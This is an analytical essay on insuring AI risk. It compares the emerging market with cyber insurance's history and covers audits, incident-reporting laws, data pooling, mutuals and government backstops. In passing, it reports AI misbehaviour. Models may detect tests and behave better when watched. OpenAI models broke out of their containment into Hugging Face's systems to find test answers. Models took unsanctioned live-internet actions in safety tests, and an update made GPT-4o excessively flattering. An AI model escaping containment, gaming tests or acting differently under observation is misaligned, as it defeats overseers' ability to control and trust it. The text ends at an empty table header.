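The arrangement could make the tests stricter than those in the payment card system, where shops chose and paid assessors that bore none of the cost of a breach. An insurer that certifies a faulty agent may have to pay for the damage. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC itself bears. If other insurers carry most of the risk while AIUC earns fees from each sale, it has a reason to certify more customers.

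Property insurers set a precedent for writing technical standards when they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards. Its mark became an informal condition of insurance, and building codes later required certified products. But the laboratory served the whole industry, while the AIUC-1 standard belongs to one company in the market. Rival insurers may hesitate to rely on it, particularly if they would have to share information about their customers.

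Electrical equipment also stays much the same after testing, but an AI agent's behaviour can change whenever a developer updates the underlying model. AIUC-1 does not include controls for model developers. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, then withdrew the update a week later. A fault like that could appear and disappear between quarterly tests.

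### What an auditor can measure

An auditor can measure how often a model makes mistakes on a fixed set of questions and how often known attacks get past its safeguards. The auditor can also check whether the safeguards a company describes exist, who has access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and whether anyone reviews incidents.

Rare failures are much harder to rule out than common ones. If an agent passes 1,000 independent tests without an error, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that handles a million conversations a year would fail about 3,000 times. This may not matter if a typical failure costs $20, but it would if one in a hundred cost $1 million.

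Average results are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks. If one kind of attack succeeds 2% of the time, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also invent methods that weren't in the test.

A third difficulty is that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would with a real customer. This has no close parallel in network security. Testers can make their tests more realistic or look for signs in the model's internal workings that it has detected the test, but neither method is reliable enough to rule this out.

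Most tests also examine one agent at a time. Trout and colleagues worry that agents from different companies will interact in ways nobody planned, as trading programs have done in market crashes. They estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full time. For an insurer, these failures are an accumulation risk that certifying each customer's agent separately would miss.

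The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that the most capable AI models are exposing the limits of today's testing. Audits are still useful to an underwriter because they are best at measuring frequent, moderate losses, which insurers also find easiest to cover.

### Auditing the developers

A company that buys an AI agent can test it but usually cannot inspect how the developer trained or secured the model. Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to work on how outsiders could inspect these things. AVERI wants auditors to check developers' safety and security claims against confidential company information, much as financial auditors check accounts. Its researchers have proposed four levels of assurance,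 starting with short audits that rely partly on what the developer provides. The highest level would require continuous checks that work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor, and developing those checks would take further research.

The nonprofit Fathom developed a different proposal, in which a government licenses independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The government decides which harms the system should prevent, and the IVOs work out the technical tests and apply them. CSIS, whose paper Fathom funded, describes three versions:

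| | Connecticut | Ohio | Federal discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since June 2026, pilot from July 2027 | Bill, in committee in August 2026 | Released June 2026 |
| Who licenses the IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | Attorney general | NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Who must use them | Nobody | Nobody | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
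| Legal effect | Courts give the verification defined weight as evidence | Courts presume the firm is not liable, unless there is strong proof of misconduct or concealment | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Banks chose and paid credit rating agencies in the same way before the 2008 financial crisis, and could look for one that would give a risky investment a good rating. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio rules bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they verify or working for them.

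These rules would help, but they wouldn't remove the incentive to please a client. Scanning companies approved by the payment card council still passed a shop with security flaws. Secret tests would be a useful check on IVOs too.

Illinois and New York now require frontier developers to get outside audits, but neither state licenses the auditors or sets standards for their independence, according to CSIS. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to require audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and what can go wrong.

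Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also wants Congress to make outside checks compulsory. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower overall pace of development. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. They could see training decisions and internal warnings that an auditor who tests only the finished model would miss. However, Anthropic entered this arrangement voluntarily and can end it.

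*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt to shape the rules to suit itself. The charge has some basis, because a large developer can afford an audit more easily than a small rival. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year and 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. A revenue threshold like the one in the federal draft would spare the smallest firms but wouldn't much help a company just above it. Anthropic's interest in the outcome doesn't show that the tests would be ineffective.

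### Who has to report an AI incident

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American law to make frontier developers report serious incidents. It lets companies design their own safeguards but makes them disclose evidence about how those safeguards work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law takes this approach because AI changes so quickly that early rules may be wrong, but waiting to regulate may mean acting only after the damage is done.

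New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and for makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU, most powerful models | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Makers of the systems |
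| What counts | Catastrophic harm; injury from stolen weights or loss of control; some deception by a model | Similar safety incidents | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | The same |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, less for deaths and the most serious disruption |
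| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | The same for most breaches of the high-risk rules |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Illinois also passed a law in July 2026, with a 72-hour deadline.

The EU's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to CSIS, an amending regulation took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. In practice, this should also delay the incident-reporting duty, which applies only to systems the rules classify as high-risk. The duties on general-purpose models were not affected. CSIS gives the AI Act's top fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover, which applies to practices the law bans outright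 rather than to late incident reports.

The American penalties are small for the companies concerned. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that SB 53's $1 million limit applies even to an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's 3% would be $600 million. Schwarcz and Wolff still support California's choice to emphasise reporting over liability, because they think insurers failed for two decades to collect the equivalent cyber data.

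SB 53's definitions may limit the data on incidents more than its penalties do. Under the law, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so a developer might not have to report a similar event unless it met one of the law's other tests. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

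Even a broad definition of catastrophe would leave out most of the losses insurers pay for. A retailer whose AI agent orders $2 million of unwanted stock doesn't have to report it under these laws, because the retailer didn't develop the model and nobody died. The EU's high-risk rules come closer to ordinary business use, but Trout and colleagues note that much of the data will go only to the authorities. California must publish an anonymised summary of its reports every year from 2027, but unless incidents are common, each summary will contain too few cases to help an underwriter set a price.

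### Washington and the state laws

The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws, but Congress has not yet passed a statute that does so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and the developer xAI had brought against the original.

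Congress could override state laws more securely. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the federal discussion draft that included IVOs would have blocked state rules on model development for three years. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, then put the parts about frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. An announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) says the bill bases duties on a developer's size and creates one national standard for transparency, audits and incident reports.

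The override is narrower than in the draft and covers only those three subjects, but they are exactly the ones SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law deal with. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that nothing in the bill ties the override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, the states could still lose their laws, with no federal duties to replace them.

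The bill could improve the data, at least on frontier models. A summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) lists unauthorised access to model weights as an incident, with no mention of injury. A new official in the Commerce Department would receive the reports and license the IVOs. Insurers would also find one federal definition easier to use than several state ones.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and in November Trahan called for a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. That version would preserve stricter state laws, but developers might again face several definitions and deadlines for the same incident.

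### Public databases and the aviation model

Most data on AI incidents comes from volunteers and the news. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and links them to published reports, while the OECD's monitor searches news articles automatically. RAND found that these databases contain many deepfake incidents and few business losses. Trout and colleagues add that the databases lack the detail needed to price insurance and include broad social harms that nobody could sue over.

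An agent's failures can also go unnoticed because, unlike a program that crashes, an agent can keep producing plausible but wrong answers. If it misreads one invoice in a hundred, its owner may not find out for months, and journalists will probably never hear about it.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their AI claims with public data, and NIST to run a confidential database modelled on NASA's aviation incident reporting system. Entries would record the model, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the cause and any available technical logs. CSIS supports the idea and divides it into two tracks. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily, in return for anonymity and some protection from enforcement. A law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, and would keep those reports out of lawsuits and public records requests.

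One argument for the scheme is that reports of AI incidents are often safer to share than reports of cyberattacks. A report that a chatbot invented a medical billing code gives criminals nothing to use. But a report on how someone tricked an agent into sending money could help others repeat the trick until the developer fixes the flaw.

The voluntary track may be harder to build than CSIS suggests. CSIS says it needs no new law, but NIST, unlike the aviation regulator, has no penalties to waive in return for reports. A company that reports a faulty agent mostly fears state officials and its customers' lawyers, whom NIST cannot bind. Trout and colleagues themselves doubt that voluntary reporting would persuade developers to disclose embarrassing near misses.

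Individual employees might be more forthcoming, as pilots are. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential reporting channel open to the public as well as to developers. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill omits the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee could lose their job for using the channel.

CSIS also expects actuaries to use the voluntary reports to estimate how often losses occur, but these reports, like CIRCIA's, aren't enough on their own. If a database receives 200 reports about billing agents one year and 400 the next, the agents may have failed twice as often, twice as many companies may have used them, or the same companies may have become more willing to report. The aviation system is valuable mainly because it reveals hazards that nobody knew about. An insurer could use an AI version to write better questions for applicants, but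 would still need usage figures to set prices.

### What underwriters do with standards and audits

AIUC's policy links insurance to a standard most directly. Munich Re tests the models whose performance it guarantees, and Beazley asks about a customer's AI governance, but neither practice depends on a common standard.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI website, argues that insurers should make a framework such as NIST's a condition of full cover. It cites cyber insurance, where firms with good safeguards pay lower premiums, as proof that this works. But those discounts had little effect, and insurers achieved more by refusing customers who lacked specific measures such as multi-factor authentication. AI has no comparable short list of measures yet.

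A certificate also leaves out much of what determines the size of a claim. Trout and colleagues give the example of two certified agents, one that trades on its own for a brokerage and one that summarises documents inside a law firm. Both agents could use the same model and safeguards, yet the trading agent could lose far more money before anyone stopped it. An underwriter needs to know whether an agent acts or only recommends, who reviews its decisions, and whether it deals with the public.

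CSIS suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner could ask insurers to offer lower prices or restore AI cover to customers with verified systems. Such a discount might be justified even if verification did not make systems safer, because it could help customers defeat legal claims. Suppose a customer's agent harms ten people a year, each of whom could claim $100,000. If verification allowed the customer to defeat six of those claims under a law like Ohio's bill, the insurer's costs would fall from $1 million to $400,000, although the agent would still harm ten people.

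## How long each stage took, and which parts carry over to AI

The insurers who sold the first internet policies had a little-used code of practice and hardly any reports of losses. An AI insurer in 2026 can already draw on a national framework, certifiable standards and some compulsory incident reporting. How far AI is ahead of cyber at the same age depends on which starting date is used for AI. It could be the end of 2018, when Munich Re launched its performance guarantees, or late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The recent exclusions mostly concern generative AI, which spread quickly after that release.

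| Stage | Cyber | Years from April 1997 | AI | Years from end of 2018 | Years from late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | April 1997 | 0 | End of 2018 | 0 | – |
| Disclosure law in force | July 2003 (SB 1386) | 6 | January 2026 (SB 53) | 7 | 3 |
| Audit standard | December 2004 (PCI DSS) | 8 | December 2023 (ISO 42001) | 5 | 1 |
| First admitted policy | 2007 | 10 | None by September 2026 | More than 7 | More than 3 |
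| National framework | February 2014 (NIST) | 17 | January 2023 (NIST) | 4 | Less than 1 |
| Broad exclusions | January 2020 (Lloyd's order) | 23 | January 2026 (Insurance Services Office forms) | 7 | 3 |
| Controls that most insurers enforce | About 2021 | 24 | None yet | – | – |
| Compulsory incident reporting | March 2022 (CIRCIA passed) | 25 | August 2025 (EU, most powerful models) | 7 | 3 |
| First catastrophe bond | January 2023 | 26 | Proposed only | – | – |

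AI got its audit standard and national framework faster than cyber did, whether the count starts in 2018 or 2022. Its disclosure law took a year longer than California's breach law counting from 2018, but half as long counting from 2022. If the first admitted AI policy takes ten years to appear, as it did in cyber, it should arrive around the end of 2028 counting from 2018, or the end of 2032 counting from 2022. CSIS warns that a market that matures in 2046 would come far too late for AI, but it gets that date by adding cyber's twenty years to 2026. Adding them to 2018 or 2022 gives 2038 or 2042.

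The nearest equivalent of the 1997 policy may be the first cover for generative AI, which appeared in 2024. Neither of the other starting dates matches 1997 very well. Performance guarantees for narrow tools are quite different from insurance against a chatbot's bad advice, and late 2022 is when generative AI took off, before anyone insured it. If 2024 is the starting date, the framework and the audit standard came before the insurance, just as BS 7799 came before the first internet policy.

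Some of the cyber dates are debatable too. Woods and Wolff warn that others may contest any claim to be first, and they mention a 2016 Credit Suisse catastrophe bond that covered cyber losses among many other operational risks. CSIS notes that the Insurance Services Office was adding cyber exclusions to general liability policies in the 2000s, long before the Lloyd's order. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but no private firm has yet had to report under it, more than 29 years after the first cyber policy.

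The lawsuits that followed SB 1386, the earlier disclosure law, gave firms a reason to buy insurance. State officials should learn more about frontier models from SB 53's disclosures, but these probably won't lead many more firms to buy insurance.

### Three periods of cyber insurance

Woods and Wolff divide the history of cyber insurance into three periods, a division they call stylised. They start the second in 2007 because of the first admitted policy, and note that more than half of US states had breach notification laws by then. The third starts in 2018, when ransomware became the largest source of losses.

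| Period | Main cause of claims | How insurers assessed customers | Pressure on customers to improve security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental, 1997–2006 | None clearly dominant | Individual audits | Strong, for a small number of customers |
| Data breach, 2007–2017 | Stolen personal data and lawsuits | Questionnaires | Weak |
| Ransomware, from 2018 | Ransomware and payment fraud | Questionnaires, scans and cloud data | Stronger after the losses of 2020 |

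The pressure on customers fell before it rose, so the market did not improve steadily with age. AI insurers that test customers' systems thoroughly today could likewise become less thorough once they have more customers and competitors. Insurers also had little to do with the two changes in what caused claims. Legislators and card thieves brought about the first, and ransomware gangs the second. The model describes what happened in cyber insurance well, but it gives no particular reason to expect three similar periods in AI.

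Insurers have added new ways to assess customers without giving up the old ones. Many that receive data from cloud or security companies still send questionnaires. Woods and Wolff suggest that the answers show how a firm manages security, which a scan can't, and that a written statement may be more useful in a dispute over a claim.

The common estimate that cyber insurance took two decades to mature is about right if "mature" means that insurers could sell it widely at a profit. By 2017 they had standard policies, billions of dollars in premiums and low claims. CSIS argues that insurers couldn't develop the policy form until they had good loss data, which came from breaches at Target, Equifax and other large companies between 2013 and 2017. This is hard to reconcile with insurers' own filings, which show admitted policies from 2007 and some insurers still copying or guessing their prices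 ten years later.

Verifying customers' security took longer and is still incomplete. Twenty years in, insurers mostly relied on what customers told them, and within three years ransomware had made several of the largest insurers unprofitable. CSIS writes that cyber underwriters never acquired tools to see inside a customer's security, which is an overstatement because a few now get data directly from cloud companies. But the same paper also credits underwriters' requirements with determining what corporate security looked like in practice. The filings fit the first claim much better than the second.

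Policy limits also took time to grow. In 2014, 17 years after the first cyber policy, large businesses could often get no more than about $250 million of cover. Trout and colleagues think AI insurance with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry works together. AI insurers would then have to reach limits several times higher in 12 years, counting from 2018, or in even less time counting from the later start date.

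### Will insurance make AI safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to set premiums mainly by a customer's size and industry, as most cyber insurers did. An insurer can stay solvent this way, but a developer that spends more on safety doesn't get a lower premium. They doubt that insurers will do better, because most lack the expertise to test AI systems. An insurer that pays for such tests may also lose business to one that doesn't. And AI losses fall under many kinds of insurance, so perhaps no team of underwriters will see enough of them to become expert.

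In a second article, Schwarcz and Wolff add that an insurer may never know AI was involved in a loss, for example if an attacker used it to find a flaw in the victim's software. They think some AI risks are less difficult. Crashes of self-driving cars are hard to hide, and with enough of them insurers may be able to build reliable models of the risk.

For most chatbots and agents, Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, tests and audits early, without waiting for insurers. They point out that CIRCIA came twenty years after California's notification law and ten years after the first federal workshop on cyber insurance. They argue that everyone would know much more about which security controls work if compulsory reporting had started twenty years ago. They are probably right, but regulation can also be slow. CISA has spent more than four years on the CIRCIA rule. Schwarcz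 and Wolff acknowledge that regulators will struggle with many of the same choices as insurers.

The fullest reply is *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) by Cristian Trout, who is also lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Trout discloses working at AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but says the research predates the job and AIUC did not fund it. Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurance won't reduce harm automatically, but thinks it can under the right conditions.

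Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions encourage care more than moral hazard discourages it. This is most likely if the firm had too little reason to be careful before it was insured, perhaps because it is racing its rivals, expects a government rescue or is overconfident. A firm also has less reason to be careful because it can't lose more than it owns.

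Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would halve that chance, reducing expected damage by $50 million a year. But the developer can lose only its $1 billion, so it expects to save just $5 million a year and has no financial reason to pay for the safeguard. An insurer that covered the full $10 billion would expect to save $50 million a year. It could cut the developer's annual premium by $30 million in return for the safeguard, and both would gain.

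The developer wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, though. Without the safeguard, the premium would have to be at least $100 million, but the developer's own expected loss is $10 million. The insurer also has to be able to check that the safeguard works, or the developer could collect the discount without paying for the safeguard. And the law has to make the developer liable for the damage. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) on a California working group's draft report criticise the draft for suggesting that insurance without liability would make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

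Trout thinks even crude prices would help, because a premium that rises with a firm's activity discourages reckless growth. If a developer pays $2 for every thousand tasks its agents complete, doubling the number of tasks doubles the premium. But a developer that halves its error rate still pays $2 per thousand tasks, and Schwarcz and Wolff object to crude pricing for this reason. As evidence that it works, Trout cites cyber insurers' success in keeping their loss ratios under control. But after 2020 they did this mainly by raising prices, and a low loss ratio doesn't show that customers took fewer risks.

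Abraham and Sharkey predict that insurers will offer AI cover, as they did for cyber. That could happen even if Schwarcz and Wolff are right that such cover won't make AI safer. Abraham and Sharkey mistake the worldwide total of cyber premiums for the American one, but this barely weakens their argument because both markets are large.

They also recommend dividing AI liability into separate categories, which seems sensible. Insurers have long priced injuries from faulty products, so they may be willing to cover injuries caused by a warehouse robot even if they can't work out what to charge a developer for copyright claims.

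CSIS and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* accept much of Schwarcz and Wolff's history and conclude that AI needs shared data and standards from the start. Trout and colleagues describe eight interdependent parts of an insurance system. For example, an insurer may exclude losses that begin with a fault in another company's model, but it can't enforce the exclusion unless customers keep logs showing where the fault began, which a standard would have to require. Trout and colleagues expect that, by default, competition will prevent most of this system from developing, because each insurer would rather keep its own data and let others pay for research.

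Their best precedent for sharing comes from anaesthesia. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society began pooling confidential claims and using them to write safety guidance. Anaesthetists who followed it got premium reductions of 15–25%. Patient deaths fell from one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, while death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%. Other medical advances may explain some of the improvement. Anaesthetists also do fairly similar work in similar rooms, so a lesson from one hospital is likely to apply in another. Uses of AI vary more, and what is learned from a trading agent may not help a firm that uses AI to answer the phone.

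### How far AI differs from cyber risk

AI changes so quickly that last year's losses may be a poor guide to next year's. Schwarcz and Wolff see this as a reason to expect insurers to price the risk badly. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should share their data, since private records will soon lose their value anyway.

Suppose an incident report loses half its value every eight months. An insurer that collects 20 reports a month will never have the equivalent of more than about 240 new ones. A pool that collects 1,000 a month will level off at about 12,000. Rapid change therefore strengthens the case for pooling, but it also makes the pool stop improving after a few years.

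Some of the data should last longer. Trout notes that insurers already know the cost of an intellectual property lawsuit or a public relations scandal. It is harder to estimate how often AI causes such losses, partly because its use is growing so fast. Trout and colleagues present an AIUC analysis in which an index of AI incidents doubled each year between 2023 and 2025 while an index of usage grew 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. They caution that the data is noisy and covers a short period. It still suggests that an insurer should ask how much a customer uses AI, because a firm's use could grow tenfold while its revenue stays the same.

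Cyber data also went out of date, most obviously when ransomware replaced data theft as the main source of losses. AI data goes out of date faster, but one advantage is that developers also replace faulty systems quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle from development to experience in use takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with ten years for cars and fifty for nuclear plants.

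Another claimed difference is that AI losses are often accidental, while Schwarcz and Wolff describe cyber incidents as almost always intentional. The CrowdStrike outage is an exception, but the distinction is useful for routine errors. If an insurer requires a filter for a chatbot's false statements, the chatbot won't try to get around it the way a ransomware gang would try to get around security controls. But Schwarcz and Wolff think AI changes too quickly for insurers to benefit much from this difference, except in narrow, established uses.

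With agents, it is harder to separate accidents from attacks. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test. Nobody told them to attack the company, but they found and exploited a flaw in the system that was supposed to contain them. CSIS also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute. These were safety tests, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different. But an insurer that requires a barrier around an agent can't assume the agent won't try to get past it.

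AI is also changing cyber risk. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig documented a ransomware operation in which a person chose the target and an AI agent did the rest. Gangs used to need a team for this, and the cost limited how many firms were worth attacking. If agents make attacks cheap, cyber insurers' records from before 2026 may understate the risk to small customers, even those that don't use AI.

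AI seems easier to test than most risks. An insurer can send a chatbot thousands of difficult requests to see how often it fails, but it can't cause meltdowns to learn how often reactors fail. Cyber insurers could test networks too, but networks differed, so each needed its own assessment, which cost $20,000 or more. Many AI customers use the same model. If 5,000 insured firms use a model and a thorough evaluation costs $200,000, the cost is $40 per firm. The insurer would still have to check each firm's own arrangements, such as which accounts its agent can draw money from.

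Tests can also distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The results varied widely, although the models were about equally capable. Differences in the companies' safeguards appeared to explain most of the variation. Cyber insurers lacked this kind of information when they offered discounts based on a general impression.

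But insurers need access to the models and tests that are hard enough. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that some frontier models were available only to selected users and that the public benchmarks had become too easy for the newest models. Insurers therefore had no good way to judge what these models could do.

Firms kept quiet about cyber incidents largely because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity, and a hospital whose AI system gave a patient dangerous advice has the same reasons to keep quiet. CSIS and Trout and colleagues also expect AI incident data to be less sensitive than cyber data because most of it would be of little use to attackers, but attackers were not the main obstacle to sharing cyber data.

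Insurers could at least pool their claims data. According to Trout and colleagues, American competition law allows this, although it makes it harder for insurers to agree on policy wording and minimum security requirements.

### Do cyber losses stay within one firm?

CSIS argues that each organisation's own IT systems limit the damage from a cyberattack, but that a fault in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of firms at once.

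This is true of a typical data breach, since stealing Target's card numbers did not get the thieves into other shops. But NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage showed that it doesn't hold for cyber losses in general, and CSIS cites the outage elsewhere in its paper as an example of losses spreading through shared software. CSIS also suggests that cyber insurance grew partly because reinsurers could pool the risk successfully, but no cyber event has yet been large enough to test them properly.

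AI may still be more concentrated. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of deployed foundation models. If an insurer has 1,000 customers and the three companies have equal shares, a fault in one company's models could affect about 270 of them. Cyber insurers have a similar problem with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which provide about 60% of the cloud services behind AI agents. A customer that uses an AI model on one of these clouds is exposed to faults in both the model and the cloud.

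Trout and colleagues give two reasons why AI failures may not spread so far. Each developer offers several models that can fail in different ways, and most companies that build AI products keep another developer's model ready as a backup. A backup should work well if a model stops responding, but it helps much less if the model starts making subtle mistakes, because the product still appears to work and nobody switches. The eight-hour waiting period in standard cyber policies, which helped limit claims after the CrowdStrike outage, would also do little to limit claims from weeks of bad advice.

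A court ruling, such as RAND's example of one against AI screening of job applicants, can also cause losses at many firms at once. Cyber insurers already have some experience of this. Woods and Wolff describe a surge of lawsuits over websites that track their visitors, and some of these lawsuits rely on a 1988 law about video rentals. Many cyber policies cover these claims, even though nobody hacked the websites.

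Insurers can apply much of what they learned about accumulation risk in cyber to AI, including the need to record which suppliers each customer depends on. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents rely on the same models, clouds and data sources. For now, insurers control the risk mainly by setting low limits and excluding large failures at model developers. This leaves customers without cover for the losses they can do least to prevent.

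### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost up to about $50 billion, but almost none for larger ones, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the collapse of critical infrastructure. They add that no institution can insure against human extinction.

They also worry about what insurers would do after a catastrophe. The September 11 attacks cost $32.5 billion, according to Trout, and insurers responded by limiting or withdrawing terrorism cover. Banks often require such cover before they lend, so major construction projects and commercial flights stopped until the government intervened. If insurers suddenly excluded AI after a disaster, firms that had nothing to do with it might have to stop using AI.

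One proposal is for the leading developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. They would pay premiums based on their risk and activity, and share the cost of safety research. Each would have a reason to watch the others, since all of them would pay for one member's disaster. Trout prefers this to captives, which are subsidiaries that developers use to insure themselves, because a captive doesn't provide an independent inspector.

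The model is nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer gave discounts to those that did well. Serious incidents became much rarer. Trout also argues that nuclear insurers judged the risk well with very little data. By the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, whereas a government report estimated once in every 20,000. The insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

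A mutual for AI developers would have far fewer members, so it would be a poor way to pool money. Suppose five developers each have a 1% annual chance of causing a $10 billion catastrophe. If each pays its expected loss of $100 million a year, the mutual needs 20 years to save enough for one catastrophe, and the chance of at least one in that time is 63%. Trout accepts that pooling works badly for such risks and expects most of the benefit to come from monitoring and research.

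Monitoring may also be harder in AI than in nuclear power. American electricity companies mostly served separate areas, so they lost little by letting one another's engineers in. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. The mutual could employ its own inspectors, but members would have to trust them with secrets worth billions. A reactor also stays much the same for decades, while a developer may release several new models a year. Nuclear insurers can base premiums on years of reactor operation, but AI has no obvious equivalent.

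### Compulsory cover

Developers might not form a mutual voluntarily, so Trout suggests requiring a few major developers to buy catastrophe insurance and barring them from using captives (insurers they own) to meet the requirement. Trout thinks a broader rule that also covered routine losses would be worse, because customers and the courts already give firms some reason to prevent those losses. If private insurers refused to sell the cover, the government could make them offer it through a joint company. CSIS notes that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory liability insurance, modelled on the nuclear industry's.

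Compulsory insurance would give insurers great power over developers. If only one insurer offered the policy, its refusal to cover a developer would effectively ban that developer's work. Some supporters may want that for a reckless company. But CSIS acknowledges that it is uncomfortable to leave public safety standards to private insurers, who don't answer to voters and need to consider only their own losses.

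Even a very large policy has a limit. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would exceed the limit of any plausible policy and bankrupt the developer, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the harm could be even greater. The article proposes punitive damages, which courts can award on top of compensation.

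According to Trout and colleagues, the law professor Gabriel Weil would apply punitive damages to near misses. Suppose a developer's system causes $1 million of harm in an incident that had a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion. A court could add $100 million to the award, the expected cost of the catastrophe that didn't happen. The developer would then pay while it was still solvent. But someone would have to persuade the court that the chance was one in a thousand. If the court put it at one in a million, the added sum would be only $100,000. Other scholars want to limit punitive damages, because insurers find it easier to cover liability without them.

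*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* combines several of these ideas. It recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure, and strict liability for some AI harms. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if nobody can show it was careless.

Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that a broad version of strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off. Suppose an AI system injures a patient whose health insurance already covers the $50,000 treatment. If the company that sold the system is also liable, its liability insurance covers the same injury, and the public pays for both policies through health premiums and higher prices. Geistfeld argues that this extra cost could exceed the benefit of safer AI. The objection applies mainly to ordinary injuries.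 Few people have their own insurance against the collapse of a power grid, so compulsory cover for catastrophes would duplicate much less existing insurance.

### A government backstop

Above whatever developers and insurers can pay, CSIS and Trout and colleagues want the government to promise to cover the rest. There are two American models, the terrorism insurance programme and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which deals with nuclear accidents. CSIS compares them with a sketch for AI that it attributes to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*:

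| | Nuclear accidents | Terrorism | Sketch for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
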